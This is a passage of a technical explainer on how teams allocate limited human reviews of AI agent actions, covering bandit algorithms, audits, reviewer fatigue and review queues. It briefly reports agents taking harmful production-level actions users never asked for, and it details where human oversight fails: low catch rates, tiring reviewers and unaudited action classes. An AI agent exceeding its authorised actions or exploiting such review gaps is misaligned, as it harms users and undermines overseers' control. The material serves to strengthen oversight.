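The standard model of this problem is bandits with knapsacks, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and the puzzle of packing a knapsack of limited size. In each round, a learner picks one of m options, then sees that option's reward and how much of the budget it used, but sees nothing about the other options. Each option's rewards and budget use come from a fixed but unknown distribution. The process ends after T rounds, or earlier if the budget runs out.

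In agent oversight, each arriving action is a round in which the learner either sends the action for review, which uses one review from the budget, or lets it run, which uses none. Before choosing, the learner receives a context, which is a list of features such as the type of command, the risk score and whether the action touches production systems. Without a context, the learner could not tell actions apart and could estimate only the average value of a review.

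A team can score these options by outcome, so that a harmless action earns full marks whether or not anyone reviews it. It can also score letting an action run as zero and a review by the harm it averts. The options differ by v under both methods, but the totals differ greatly. If the most valuable review counts as 1, the total for the example day is at most 12 when scoring by averted harm and near 1,000 when scoring by outcome. Many of the bounds below grow with this total, so it helps to count only averted harm.

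The best policy that knows the distributions is hard to compute, because its choices depend on how much budget is left. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore compare their algorithms with a fixed mixture of options that has to respect the budget only on average. On the example day, such a mixture reviews a share x of the routine actions, y of the moderate ones and z of the severe ones, chosen to

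maximise 9x + 90y + 200z, subject to 900x + 90y + 10z ≤ 50.

This is a linear program, meaning that the total and the limit are both weighted sums. The solution is z = 1, y = 4/9 and x = 0, worth 240, which matches the earlier rule of reviewing every severe action and 44% of the moderate ones. That rule collects only 227 on average because reviews run out on busy days, and the linear program ignores this. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that the program's value is never below what the best real policy collects, so an algorithm that comes close to that value also comes close to the best policy.

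Their main result is a regret of at most order

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B),

up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the best policy's expected total and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The term √(m·OPT) is the ordinary cost of trying out m options, and it remains even when the budget is unlimited. The other term arises because the trials use up the budget. With about B/m reviews per option, estimates are off by roughly √(m/B), and the learner can lose that share of the total. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

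Suppose a team can spend each review on any one of four agents, and reviews of the best one are worth 0.24 on average. With 50 reviews, OPT is 12 and the two terms add up to about 10, before constants and logarithms, so under the bound the team could lose most of that value. With 5,000 reviews, OPT is 1,200 and the terms add up to 103, which is less than 9% of OPT.

### Optimistic estimates and a price

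Most algorithms for this problem combine two ideas. One is the price on the budget from the pacing rules. The other is optimism, which means treating each option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, use both in a model where the expected reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, with unknown weights. Because the weights are shared, a review of one database change also provides information about similar ones. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, adapt the method to the choice between a person and a model. For a review team that scores averted harm, it works like this:

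1. Estimate from past reviews what a review of this action is worth and how long it will take, with a margin of error for each.
2. Add the margin to the estimated value and subtract it from the estimated time.
3. Review the action if this optimistic value exceeds the price of the optimistic time.
4. Raise the price if the review used more than the planned B/T, and lower it otherwise.

For instance, suppose that every review takes the same time, that the margin is 2/√n hours after n reviews, and that the team reviews an action only if its optimistic value exceeds one hour of averted harm. Shell commands have averaged 0.6 hours over 100 reviews, so their optimistic value is 0.8 and the team lets them run. Database changes have averaged 0.5 hours over only four reviews, so their optimistic value is 1.5 and the team reviews the next one. If the average stays at 0.5, the optimistic value falls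 to one hour after 16 reviews, and the team stops. The team therefore spends its trial reviews on the kinds of action it knows least about, and ends the trial once further reviews are unlikely to be worthwhile.

### How large a budget the theory needs

Agrawal and Devanur's guarantee requires B to be larger than m·T^(3/4), where m is now the number of features. With ten features and 1,000 actions, that is about 1,780 reviews, more than the number of actions. A team that reviews 5% of its actions meets the condition only beyond 1.6 billion actions, which would take more than 4,000 years at 1,000 a day. One obstacle is that the algorithm needs an early estimate of what a unit of budget is worth to set the scale of its prices. Agrawal and Devanur leave budgets as small as m√T, about 316 reviews in the 1,000-action example, as an open problem.

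*Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022) reduces the condition to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also gives an explicit formula that a team can use to check what the condition means in practice. The table assumes ten features. For the explicit formula, it also assumes ten distinct kinds of action, a weight vector of length 1 and 95% confidence.

| Result | Condition on the budget | Reviews needed for 1,000 actions | Actions before a 5% budget is enough |
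|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Devanur | above m·T^(3/4) | 1,780 | 1.6 billion |
| Reid and colleagues | above √m·T^(3/4) | 560 | 16 million |
| *Conversion Model* | explicit, of order √T | 26,000 | 1.5 billion |

The last row has a much better rate, but its constants are so large that it barely helps at a 5% budget. The first two rows omit constants, so they give only orders of magnitude.

Other methods assume that the budget is a fixed share of the traffic. *Optimal Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Realizability via Regression Oracles* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) replaces the weighted sum with any prediction model trainable step by step. Its main result needs a budget proportional to T, and a two-stage version for smaller budgets again needs the T^(3/4) condition in the linear case. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues,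 2023) also gets its best guarantee when B is proportional to T, and *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) still makes this assumption.

A 5% budget is a fixed share, so it formally qualifies, but the bounds are again too loose for a day of traffic. It is easier to learn which of a few ready-made policies is best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives a regret bound of order (1 + OPT/B)·√(KT·log|Π|) for K options and a set of |Π| candidate policies. With two options, 100 candidates and the example day's values, the bound is 119, compared with a total of 12. The bound grows like √T and the total like T, so the bound drops below the total after about 98,000 actions, or a little over three months, and reaches a tenth of it after 27 years. *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* (2015) makes this approach practical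 to compute, but notes that the bound is trivial for budgets of order √(KT·log(dT|Π|)), where d is the number of resources. For this team's day, that is about 150 reviews, before constants.

According to the textbook, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that shrinks as a share of the optimum when the budget is very small, specifically when OPT ≤ B ≤ √(KT)/2. With two options and 1,000 actions, this covers budgets of up to 22 reviews. A team with 50 reviews a day is not far above that range, so it should take its first estimates from old logs, sandbox tests and written severity classes, then use its own reviews to correct them.

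### When the distributions change

These results all assume that each option's distribution stays fixed. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) drop that assumption in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*. Regret then cannot shrink relative to the total, because the learner faces the spend-or-save dilemma without even seeing values on arrival. Their algorithm collects at least a share of order 1/log T of what the best fixed mixture collects, minus a smaller regret term. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a share of a higher order, even with two options and one resource.

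The textbook gives this ratio as (d + 1)²·⌈log T⌉. For one resource and 1,000 actions, using natural logarithms, the ratio is 28, which guarantees less than 4% of the benchmark. Reviewing a random 5% of actions does better. The logarithmic ratio is more useful when the budget is a far smaller share of traffic, since reviewing one random action per 1,000 would collect only 0.1% of the benchmark. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) states that for budgets proportional to T, the best possible guarantee is the share B/T, which the price rule also provides.

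This problem can arise without an adversary. Slivkins and colleagues point out that a single switch from one fixed distribution to another rules out vanishing regret against the standard benchmarks, and a new model version is such a switch. They obtain vanishing regret for a limited number of switches only by comparing their algorithm with a weaker benchmark.

### A test on decisions by people

Reid and colleagues tested the method on problems where a learner decides, case by case, whether to use a model's answer or spend some of its budget on a person's. They began with artificial data that fit the linear model, with 20 features, 50,000 cases and a budget of 8,000. Regret grew more slowly than the number of cases, so the average loss per case kept falling. Ignoring constants, their guarantee would need a budget of about 15,000. This suggests that the method can work with smaller budgets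 than the theory requires.

They also compared it with a simpler rule that uses advance knowledge of how well the model will do on each case and defers to the person when that falls below the best possible cut-off. When people were good at the cases where the model was bad, the learned policy was not much better than this rule. It did better when the person's skill was unrelated to the model's, because it could learn where the person would help. This supports the earlier point that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to where reviews are valuable.

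In one of the two datasets of real human answers used for testing, 396 people each solved ten 18-item packing puzzles with a three-minute limit. The alternative to using a person's answer was a simple algorithm with nearly the same average score but different strengths. With no budget limit, the learned policy clearly beat both the people alone and the algorithm alone. With budgets of T/2 and T/4, regret was substantially higher because the policy had fewer human answers to learn from. Even without a budget limit, regret grew roughly like t^(2/3) instead of the predicted √t. Reid and colleagues suspect that the noise in real answers depends on the case, which the theory's assumptions exclude.

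In the other dataset, 145 people made 28,997 classifications of images with added noise, and the time each person took counted against the budget. The method did markedly worse at T/4 with the weaker of two image models. Some people took far longer than most, and the learner couldn't predict who would. T/4 was the smallest budget in the real-data tests, but it is five times the 5% in the example, so these results are weak evidence that a learner could work within an agent team's budget.

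*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) extends online deferral to a changing pool of experts, such as reviewers who work different shifts. The learner's regret is of order (n + nₑ)·T^(2/3), where n is the number of possible labels and nₑ the number of experts, and it improves to √T when noise is low. With two labels, three reviewers and 1,000 actions, the general bound is 500 before constants, so it also needs long streams.

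### When nobody sees what an unreviewed action did

Reid and colleagues consider two kinds of feedback. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. With full information, when a person decides, it also sees how the model would have done. Performance was similar under both, but either way the learner finds out how the model did whenever it relies on the model.

A team that oversees agents often doesn't find out whether an unreviewed action caused harm. It may discover a leaked password months later, or never. This is selective feedback, in which the team learns the truth about an action only if somebody reviewed it. If the software records every action without a complaint as a success, it counts hidden harms as successes too.

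Suppose an agent makes 20 database changes a day, 5% of them are harmful, and each harmful one takes 50 hours to repair. If reviewers catch every harmful change, a review saves an average of 2.5 hours. The shadow price is one hour, so the team should review every database change. If it reviews the first ten, there is a 60% chance that all are harmless (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The team would then estimate that the harm rate is zero and that a review is worth less than the shadow price. If it acts on that estimate, it stops reviewing database changes and gets no new data to correct the estimate. About one harmful change a day then runs unchecked, which adds up to 12,500 hours of repairs over 250 working days.

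If the team could see the harm from unreviewed changes, it would have a 95% chance of noticing the mistake within three days. If two of the first ten changes happen to be harmful, the team overestimates the risk, but it keeps reviewing and soon gets a better estimate. So under selective feedback, the errors that last are those that make a class look safer than it is.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in deferral, where the learner buys an expert's answers and also learns to correct their predictable errors. Poor early corrections can make a useful expert look too expensive, and if the learner then stops asking, it gets no more answers to help it improve the corrections. The proposed algorithm adds a bonus for experts who might still prove useful, but it needs to see the true outcome in every round and assumes that buying an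 answer doesn't change that outcome. A review that stops an action does change the outcome, and leaves the team with only the reviewer's opinion of what would have happened.

### Pessimistic estimates

One remedy is to assume that a class of action is as harmful as the data plausibly allow. After ten harmless reviews in a row, the harm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so the team would value a review of a database change at up to 13 hours and keep reviewing. A review is worth doing only if the harm rate is above 2%, and the team needs 149 harmless reviews in a row to rule out a rate that high. A class with a true harm rate of 5% has about one chance in 2,000 of producing that many in a row.

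Pessimism about the action is the same as optimism about the review, so the algorithm in the numbered steps is already optimistic about reviews. The version that Reid and colleagues use is optimistic about both options. That is sensible when the learner sees what happens after it relies on the model, because the outcomes soon correct any excess optimism. Under selective feedback, the team gets no evidence to correct excess optimism about unreviewed actions, so it should be optimistic only about reviews.

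Pessimism takes many reviews when there are many classes. Clearing ten harmless ones takes 1,490 reviews, or the whole budget for 30 days. The team can reduce this number by grouping similar actions or using logs from a sandbox. Pessimism also fails once a class has passed the test and the team has stopped reviewing it, because the team then has no new reviews to show whether a later model version makes riskier database changes.

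### Random audits

A random audit is a review of an action picked by chance, whatever its risk score. Since every action has some chance of selection, no class goes unchecked forever. On the example day, a team might use 40 reviews for the most valuable actions and pick ten of the other 960 at random. Together, the ten audits are worth about 0.7 on average, while reviewing another ten moderate actions would be worth 10, so auditing reduces the day's total value of 240 by about 4%.

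The team can't take a plain average of the audits and its other reviews, because it chose most of the other actions for their high risk. Suppose that over 30 days, the 1,200 targeted reviews find 60 harmful actions and the 300 audits find three. A plain average gives a harm rate of 63/1,500, or 4.2%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed action 1/q times, where q was its probability of selection. The targeted actions had a probability of 1, so each counts once, and the audited actions had a probability of 10/960, so each counts 96 times. The estimate is then 60 + 3 × 96 = 348 harmful actions among 30,000, or 1.2%.

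Weighted counts are right on average because an action sampled with probability q counts 1/q times, so its expected contribution equals its own value. They can still be far off in a single month. If three audits find harm, the number of harmful actions among those the team didn't target could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 840. The software should record q when it makes each decision, since the team may be unable to reconstruct it after the threshold changes. The same weights are useful for recalibrating a risk score, which would otherwise be fitted mostly to actions that already had high scores.

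If all n audits are clean, the highest harm rate p consistent with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%.

| Clean audits | Highest plausible harm rate | Days needed at ten audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 |

A month of clean audits therefore bounds the harm rate at about 1%, so nearly ten of the 960 daily actions could still be harmful. This bound holds only if reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they catch only half of the harmful actions they review, the bound doubles to 2%. With perfect detection, finding one harmful action among the 300 audited raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

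The 1% applies to the unreviewed traffic as a whole. If the audits are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has only 30, and its harm rate could be as high as 9.5%. The bound still holds when harmful actions come in bursts, because the team chooses which actions to audit at random. Like the log, the count should start again after a model update.

Random audits also take a long time to find harmful actions in a small class. In the database example, about one of the 960 actions outside the targeted reviews is harmful each day, so ten random audits a day take 96 days on average to find the first one. If the team reserves one audit a day for a random database change, finding the first one takes 20 days on average. Reserving a few audits for each class with severe possible consequences is therefore a better use of the same reviews than drawing them all from one pool.

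### Reviews that measure harm

Reviews meant to prevent harm should go to different actions than reviews meant to measure it. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study reviews used for measurement. A firm has cheap AI predictions for many tasks, such as survey questions, and a limited number of human answers to correct them. The goal is to have accurate averages for all the tasks at the end, whereas the goal in bandits with knapsacks is to earn the highest total reward along the way.

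If the firm knew how hard each task was, the best plan would follow a rule Neyman published in 1934, in which the number of human answers for each task is proportional to √(w·A/c). Here w is the task's importance, c is the cost of an answer, and A is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI prediction.

The same rule can divide 300 audits between two classes of agent action. Suppose agents make 900 file edits a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and 50 payments, of which 10% are harmful. Each harmful action does the same damage, and the team wants to estimate how many there are in total. Each class's share of the audits is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of its actions that are harmful. This product is about 28 for file edits and 15 for payments, so about 196 audits go to file edits and 104 to payments. A team that wanted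 only to prevent harm would use all 300 on payments, where an audit is 100 times as likely to find a harmful action.

The firm doesn't know A in advance, so Ye and colleagues' algorithm estimates it from the answers it buys and adds a margin for uncertainty. An audit team needs that margin too. Without it, the rule would have the same problem as before. It would stop auditing any class with no harmful audits so far, because the estimated variation for that class is zero.

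In simulations with 2,000 human answers, the algorithm's error measure was 3.4% above that of an ideal plan that knew every A, while an even split's was 36.4% above. The algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer answers to match the accuracy of an even split. On a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. The hardest question had ten times the remaining variation of the easiest, but the number of answers a question should get depends on the square root of that variation, so it needed only about three times as many. A team can therefore reasonably start its audits with an even split across classes, unless the classes differ greatly in size or severity.

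An audit that only measures harm can also take place after the action has run, when reviewers have time and can see what the action did. This suits classes of actions in which mistakes are easy to repair. The team should audit irreversible actions before they run, so that the review can also stop the harm.

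## Reviewers who tire and queues that build up

The allocation rules so far are based on a reviewer who catches harmful actions with a fixed probability and answers at once. In practice, reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions after they have checked a lot, and an action sent to a busy reviewer has to wait. In the value formula, tiredness lowers c, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and waiting raises D, the loss caused by the pause.

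### What 1,053 testers caught

The most direct evidence on c comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through Claude Code's automatic check.

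| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. This difference supports the earlier point that people and software can miss the same things.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But most of the problem was there from the start, when testers already missed about five dangerous commands in six. On these figures, a team that only limits the number of prompts can hope for a catch rate of 17% at best, far below the 50% and 80% in the earlier worked examples. At such rates, many reviews stop being worthwhile. Reviewing the email of customer records was worth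 1.46 hours at a catch rate of 50%, but it is worth nothing at 13.5% and loses a third of an hour at 5%, unless the reviewer also stops fewer good emails.

The study is weak evidence about dedicated reviewers with few cases. The testers were approving prompts in the middle of other work, on code they had no stake in, and each saw one planted command among mostly harmless ones. Someone whose only job is to read ten preselected actions a day, several of them harmful, might do much better. Tiredness also may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

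The 97% approval rate in ordinary use is consistent with these results. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have also reduced the number of prompts they see, either by turning on the mode that skips them or by telling the software not to ask again about shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

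### When more review makes a system less safe

Assuming a fixed catch rate also means assuming that reviewers agree on what counts as harm. Turan assembled 125 coding-agent actions, most of them ambiguous or disguised, and labelled each one as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked. A language model then labelled them in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a reviewer strict about compliance. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Simulated reviewers are a poor guide to how much real ones would disagree, but if people differ by a similar amount, the value of a review depends on who does it.

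Turan also modelled tiredness. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review before levelling off at 20%. Turan then varied the risk-score cut-off and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the software never sent them for review or because a tired reviewer missed them.

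| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if people review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full review in every row. As Turan says, the peak follows from the assumed curve, which no data on people support yet. The peak also depends on the extra actions being mostly harmless. Reviewing them catches little and leaves the reviewer more tired when dangerous actions come up. If all actions were equally dangerous, every extra review would still catch something, so more review would always help even as the catch rate fell. Agent traffic certainly includes plenty of harmless actions, so the remaining uncertainty is how fast real reviewers tire.

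Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a person's accuracy with a curve based on psychological research, with a short warm-up, an S-shaped decline and full recovery overnight. In one example, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%. They train a policy that uses both the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled. Penalties on workload, like the one in the pacing rules, keep the policy within its budget. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than methods that ignore tiredness when the same share of cases went to people. But the people in these tests were simulated too, and they tired in the way the method assumes.

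### How many reviews one person should do

Suppose the values in the running example (0.01, 1 and 20) hold for a fresh reviewer. Suppose also that the catch rate follows Turan's curve with C = 10, so that it reaches 20% at the fiftieth review. One person reviews the n most valuable actions of the day, which arrive in random order. That person collects the value a fresh reviewer would collect, multiplied by the average catch rate over the n reviews.

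| Reviews by one person | Value if always fresh | Average catch rate | Value collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| 13 | 203 | 99% | 201 |
| 20 | 210 | 95% | 198 |
| 30 | 220 | 86% | 189 |
| 50 | 240 | 67% | 161 |
| 100 | 290 | 44% | 126 |

The best number is 13, and using the whole budget of 50 loses a fifth of the value. Anything from 10 to 20 is nearly as good as 13, so a team doesn't need to find the exact best number.

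The best number of reviews changes when more people share the work. Two people do best with about 21 reviews each and collect 217. Five people who share the budget of 50 do ten each, never tire, and collect the full 240. If the five can exceed 50 in total, they do best with 20 each, which covers every severe and moderate action and collects 274. A budget of "50 reviews a day" is therefore incomplete without the number of reviewers.

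The best number of reviews per person depends heavily on how quickly the catch rate falls. If each review after the tenth lowers the rate by one point instead of two, the best number is about 27. If each lowers it by half a point, the best number is 100, because reviewing the moderate actions then gains more than tiredness loses. A team could estimate how quickly its own reviewers tire by comparing how often they catch known problems early and late in the day.

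Tiredness also means that the threshold for review should fall towards the end of a reviewer's day, even though the reviewer is most tired then. After the tenth review, each further one lowers the catch rate on all later reviews by two percentage points. If five severe actions are still to come, worth 100 in total, another moderate review loses 2 in later misses and gains at most 1. When only one severe action is left, the loss falls to 0.4. A reviewer who checks only severe actions for the first four-fifths of the day, then moderate ones too, collects about 208, compared with 201 for the best fixed number.

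### Why waits grow near full load

Suppose one reviewer can do 50 reviews in an eight-hour day, or one every 9.6 minutes. The load is the share of that capacity in use. In the standard textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the average wait before a review starts is

load/(1 − load) × average review time.

| Reviews requested per day | Load | Average wait |
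|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 80% | 38 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 86 minutes |
| 47 | 94% | 2.5 hours |
| 49 | 98% | 7.8 hours |

The wait climbs steeply because reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one. After a burst of requests, only spare capacity can clear the backlog. The reviewer has room for ten extra reviews a day at 80% load, but only one at 98%. The formula gives long-run averages, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter waits than the last rows show.

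An allocation rule designed to use all B reviews targets 100% load, at which the long-run wait has no limit. A team whose agents have to wait for answers should therefore set B below the number of reviews its reviewers can physically do. In the example, lowering B from 50 to 40 reduces the hindsight optimum only from 240 to 230, because the ten reviews dropped are all moderate.

Large review operations show the same effect. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's simulator for its content reviewers. In one planning case, the company considered moving a queue of work to its reviewers in Texas. The move would have raised their load from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time between a post entering the queue and a decision would have risen from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds. Facebook uses a simulator because the textbook assumptions don't hold there. Arrivals and staffing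 change over the day, capacity doesn't always match demand, and nobody knows how severe a post is until someone reviews it. All three are likely true of agent actions too.

### Pricing one more item in the queue

Each decision to send something for review can also depend on the state of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) develops KL-PBD, an algorithm that takes the queue into account in this way. In the paper's setup, a language model answers a stream of questions, and each answer comes with one of K confidence levels. The system either releases the answer or defers the question to a queue for experts. The penalty is cₑ for each wrong answer released, c_exp for each deferral, and c_hold per round for each question in the queue.

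If answers at confidence level j are correct with probability hⱼ, releasing one costs cₑ(1 − hⱼ) on average. Deferring it when q questions are already waiting costs M(q), the marginal cost of one more deferral. This is the expert's fee plus the amount by which one more question in the queue raises all later costs. The best policy defers when

cₑ(1 − hⱼ) > M(q), or equivalently when hⱼ < 1 − M(q)/cₑ.

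M(q) is a shadow price that depends on the backlog instead of on the number of reviews left. A computer can calculate it backwards from the end of the stream, as in the exact rule for known traffic. Saketos and colleagues prove that M(q) never falls as the queue grows, so a longer queue never leads to more deferrals.

In the last round, M(q) = c_exp + c_hold·(q + 1 − μ)/μ, where μ is the probability that the experts finish one review in a round. The holding cost is multiplied by (q + 1 − μ)/μ because the new question waits for the q questions ahead of it and then for its own review. The table uses the settings from the paper's main tests: cₑ = 1, c_exp = 0.25, c_hold = 0.03 and μ = 0.35.

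| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost of deferring | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |

Earlier in the stream the marginal cost is at least this high, since an extra question can also hold up later ones.

The accuracies hⱼ are unknown at first. Feedback is selective, and it arrives only when an expert finishes the review. In each round, KL-PBD

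1. adds the results of newly finished reviews and updates a pessimistic estimate of each level's accuracy,
2. observes the queue length and the confidence level of the new answer,
3. computes the marginal cost of deferring as if the pessimistic estimates were true, and
4. defers if the pessimistic cost of releasing the answer is higher than that.

The pessimistic estimate, which is the lowest plausible accuracy given the reviews, starts at zero. For a stream of 100,000 questions, it reaches 50% after 20 correct answers in a row and 87% after 100. With an empty queue and the 69% threshold, the system would need 39 correct answers in a row before it trusted a level. When the experts have a long queue, the threshold is lower, so the system also learns less.

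KL-PBD's regret is its extra loss compared with the best policy that knows the accuracies and faces the same queue. If every confidence level's accuracy is at least γ from every threshold it has to clear, the regret is of order K·log(T)/γ. Without that condition, it is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Like earlier bounds, these have constants too large to be useful for one day. With 21 confidence levels and 1,000 questions, one term of the √(KT) bound alone is about 3,400, whereas releasing every answer would incur a loss of at most 1,000.

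Regret in the tests was far below the bounds. Saketos and colleagues used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the number of answers that agreed. Across 100,000 questions, KL-PBD's regret was between 100 and 452 for two models of different sizes, while the bound is about 23,000 if the confidence levels are equally common. A less cautious version, KL-PBD+, lowered the regret to between 35 and 159.

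The next table shows regret on the medical questions over 50,000 rounds for experts of different speeds. The second algorithm is similar to KL-PBD but ignores the queue. The third accounts for the queue but uses plain averages instead of pessimistic estimates.

| Chance that experts finish a review in a round | KL-PBD | Ignores the queue | Plain averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 10,060 | 596 |
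| 35% | 84 | 5,485 | 1,181 |
| 50% | 70 | 2,680 | 1,789 |
| 70% | 81 | 1,754 | 2,348 |
| 100% | 113 | 158 | 2,584 |

Ignoring the queue does little harm when experts answer immediately, but severe harm when they are slow. Plain averages fail because of selective feedback, as in the earlier example of the database changes. Learning did not always give better results, though. On the mathematics problems, treating the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right sometimes beat KL-PBD over 100,000 questions, because that share was already close to the true probability.

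KL-PBD deals with delay but assumes that experts are always right. If experts catch only a share c of the errors, a deferral saves c·cₑ(1 − hⱼ), and the threshold becomes 1 − M(q)/(c·cₑ). With c at 50%, the highest threshold in the table falls from 69% to 39%. With c at the testers' 13.6%, deferring is never worthwhile, even for answers that are certain to be wrong. The system also records missed errors as correct answers, so it learns accuracy estimates that are too high. With a reviewer who misses half the errors, a level that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 85% of the time.

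### Choosing what to review next

KL-PBD selects what enters the queue but doesn't set the order in which people review it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) covers both steps for social media posts. Software first keeps or removes each post, then determines whether to send it to a person, who can reverse the first decision. The post stays up or down while it waits, so a wrong decision does harm until someone corrects it. For an agent team, this is closer to reviewing actions after they run than to requiring approval before they run.

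Their rule, called BACID, sends a post to the queue if

β × (expected loss per period without review) × (periods the post stays relevant) ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

With K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ periods, β is 1/√(Kℓ). Suppose there are two types, both relevant for 100 periods. If the software's decision loses an average of 0.5 per period for one type and 0.1 for the other, the left-hand sides are 3.5 and 0.7. The software then sends posts of the first type for review while at most three are waiting, and posts of the second only when none are. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the next post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

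BACID uses the queue length where the pacing rule uses a price. The queue grows with each post that enters and shrinks with each finished review, so BACID needs no forecast of traffic or staffing. Its average regret per period, measured against an idealised plan based on average arrivals and capacity, grows like √ℓ, and Lykouris and Weng show that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on that rate in general. Reviewing nothing can lose an amount proportional to ℓ, and so can sending everything to the queue. In a simulation where the number of reviewers switched repeatedly between nine and two, BACID's regret stayed near zero, while policies that ignored the backlog did much worse.

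When the software also has to learn which types are harmful, optimistic estimates are not enough. Lykouris and Weng give an example with long-lived text posts, half of them harmful, and short-lived videos, 95% of them harmful. Reviewing a text post always looks more valuable, even under the most optimistic estimate for videos, so nobody reviews a video and the software keeps leaving them all up. Reviewing one video would help the software decide what to do with every later one, but the optimistic estimate leaves out that benefit. They therefore add a separate queue for types whose right default is still unclear. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. An agent team could use such a queue for a new kind of action when it doesn't yet know whether to run or block it by default.

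The harm from leaving an item unreviewed may be uncertain. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text post and a video. If nobody reviews them, the text does 2 units of harm per period for five periods, while the video does 3 in the first period and then either none or 6 in each of the next four. The video does 15 units of harm on average and the text 10, so a rule based on expected harm takes the video first. Reviewing the text first is better, because after one period the reviewer can see whether the video is spreading. In simulations with real YouTube viewing data and artificial probabilities of a violation, a rule based on this idea needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing methods to prevent as many harmful views.

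Blocked actions need a different review order, because a blocked action does no harm while it waits. If reviewers will get to every action in the queue, the order affects only how much time agents lose, so the reviewer should start with the agent that loses the most per minute of review. But if the reviewer is tiring and the catch rate is falling, there is a case for reviewing the most dangerous action first, even if another agent is losing more time.

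### Matching actions to reviewers

Reviewers also differ in what they catch and how much work they can take on. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) account for both differences with a method called DeCCaF. It first learns from past decisions how likely each reviewer is to be wrong on a given case, and needs only one reviewer's answer for each past case. It then assigns all the cases together to minimize the expected loss from errors while keeping each reviewer within their own limit.

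It helps to assign waiting cases jointly rather than one at a time. In a small example, Ana catches 90% of harmful payments and 80% of harmful database changes, while Ben catches 85% of the payments and 30% of the database changes. Each has time for one review, and a payment and a database change of equal severity are waiting. If Ana gets the payment because she is better at payments, Ben gets the database change and their catch rates add up to 1.2. Swapping the two cases raises the sum to 1.65.

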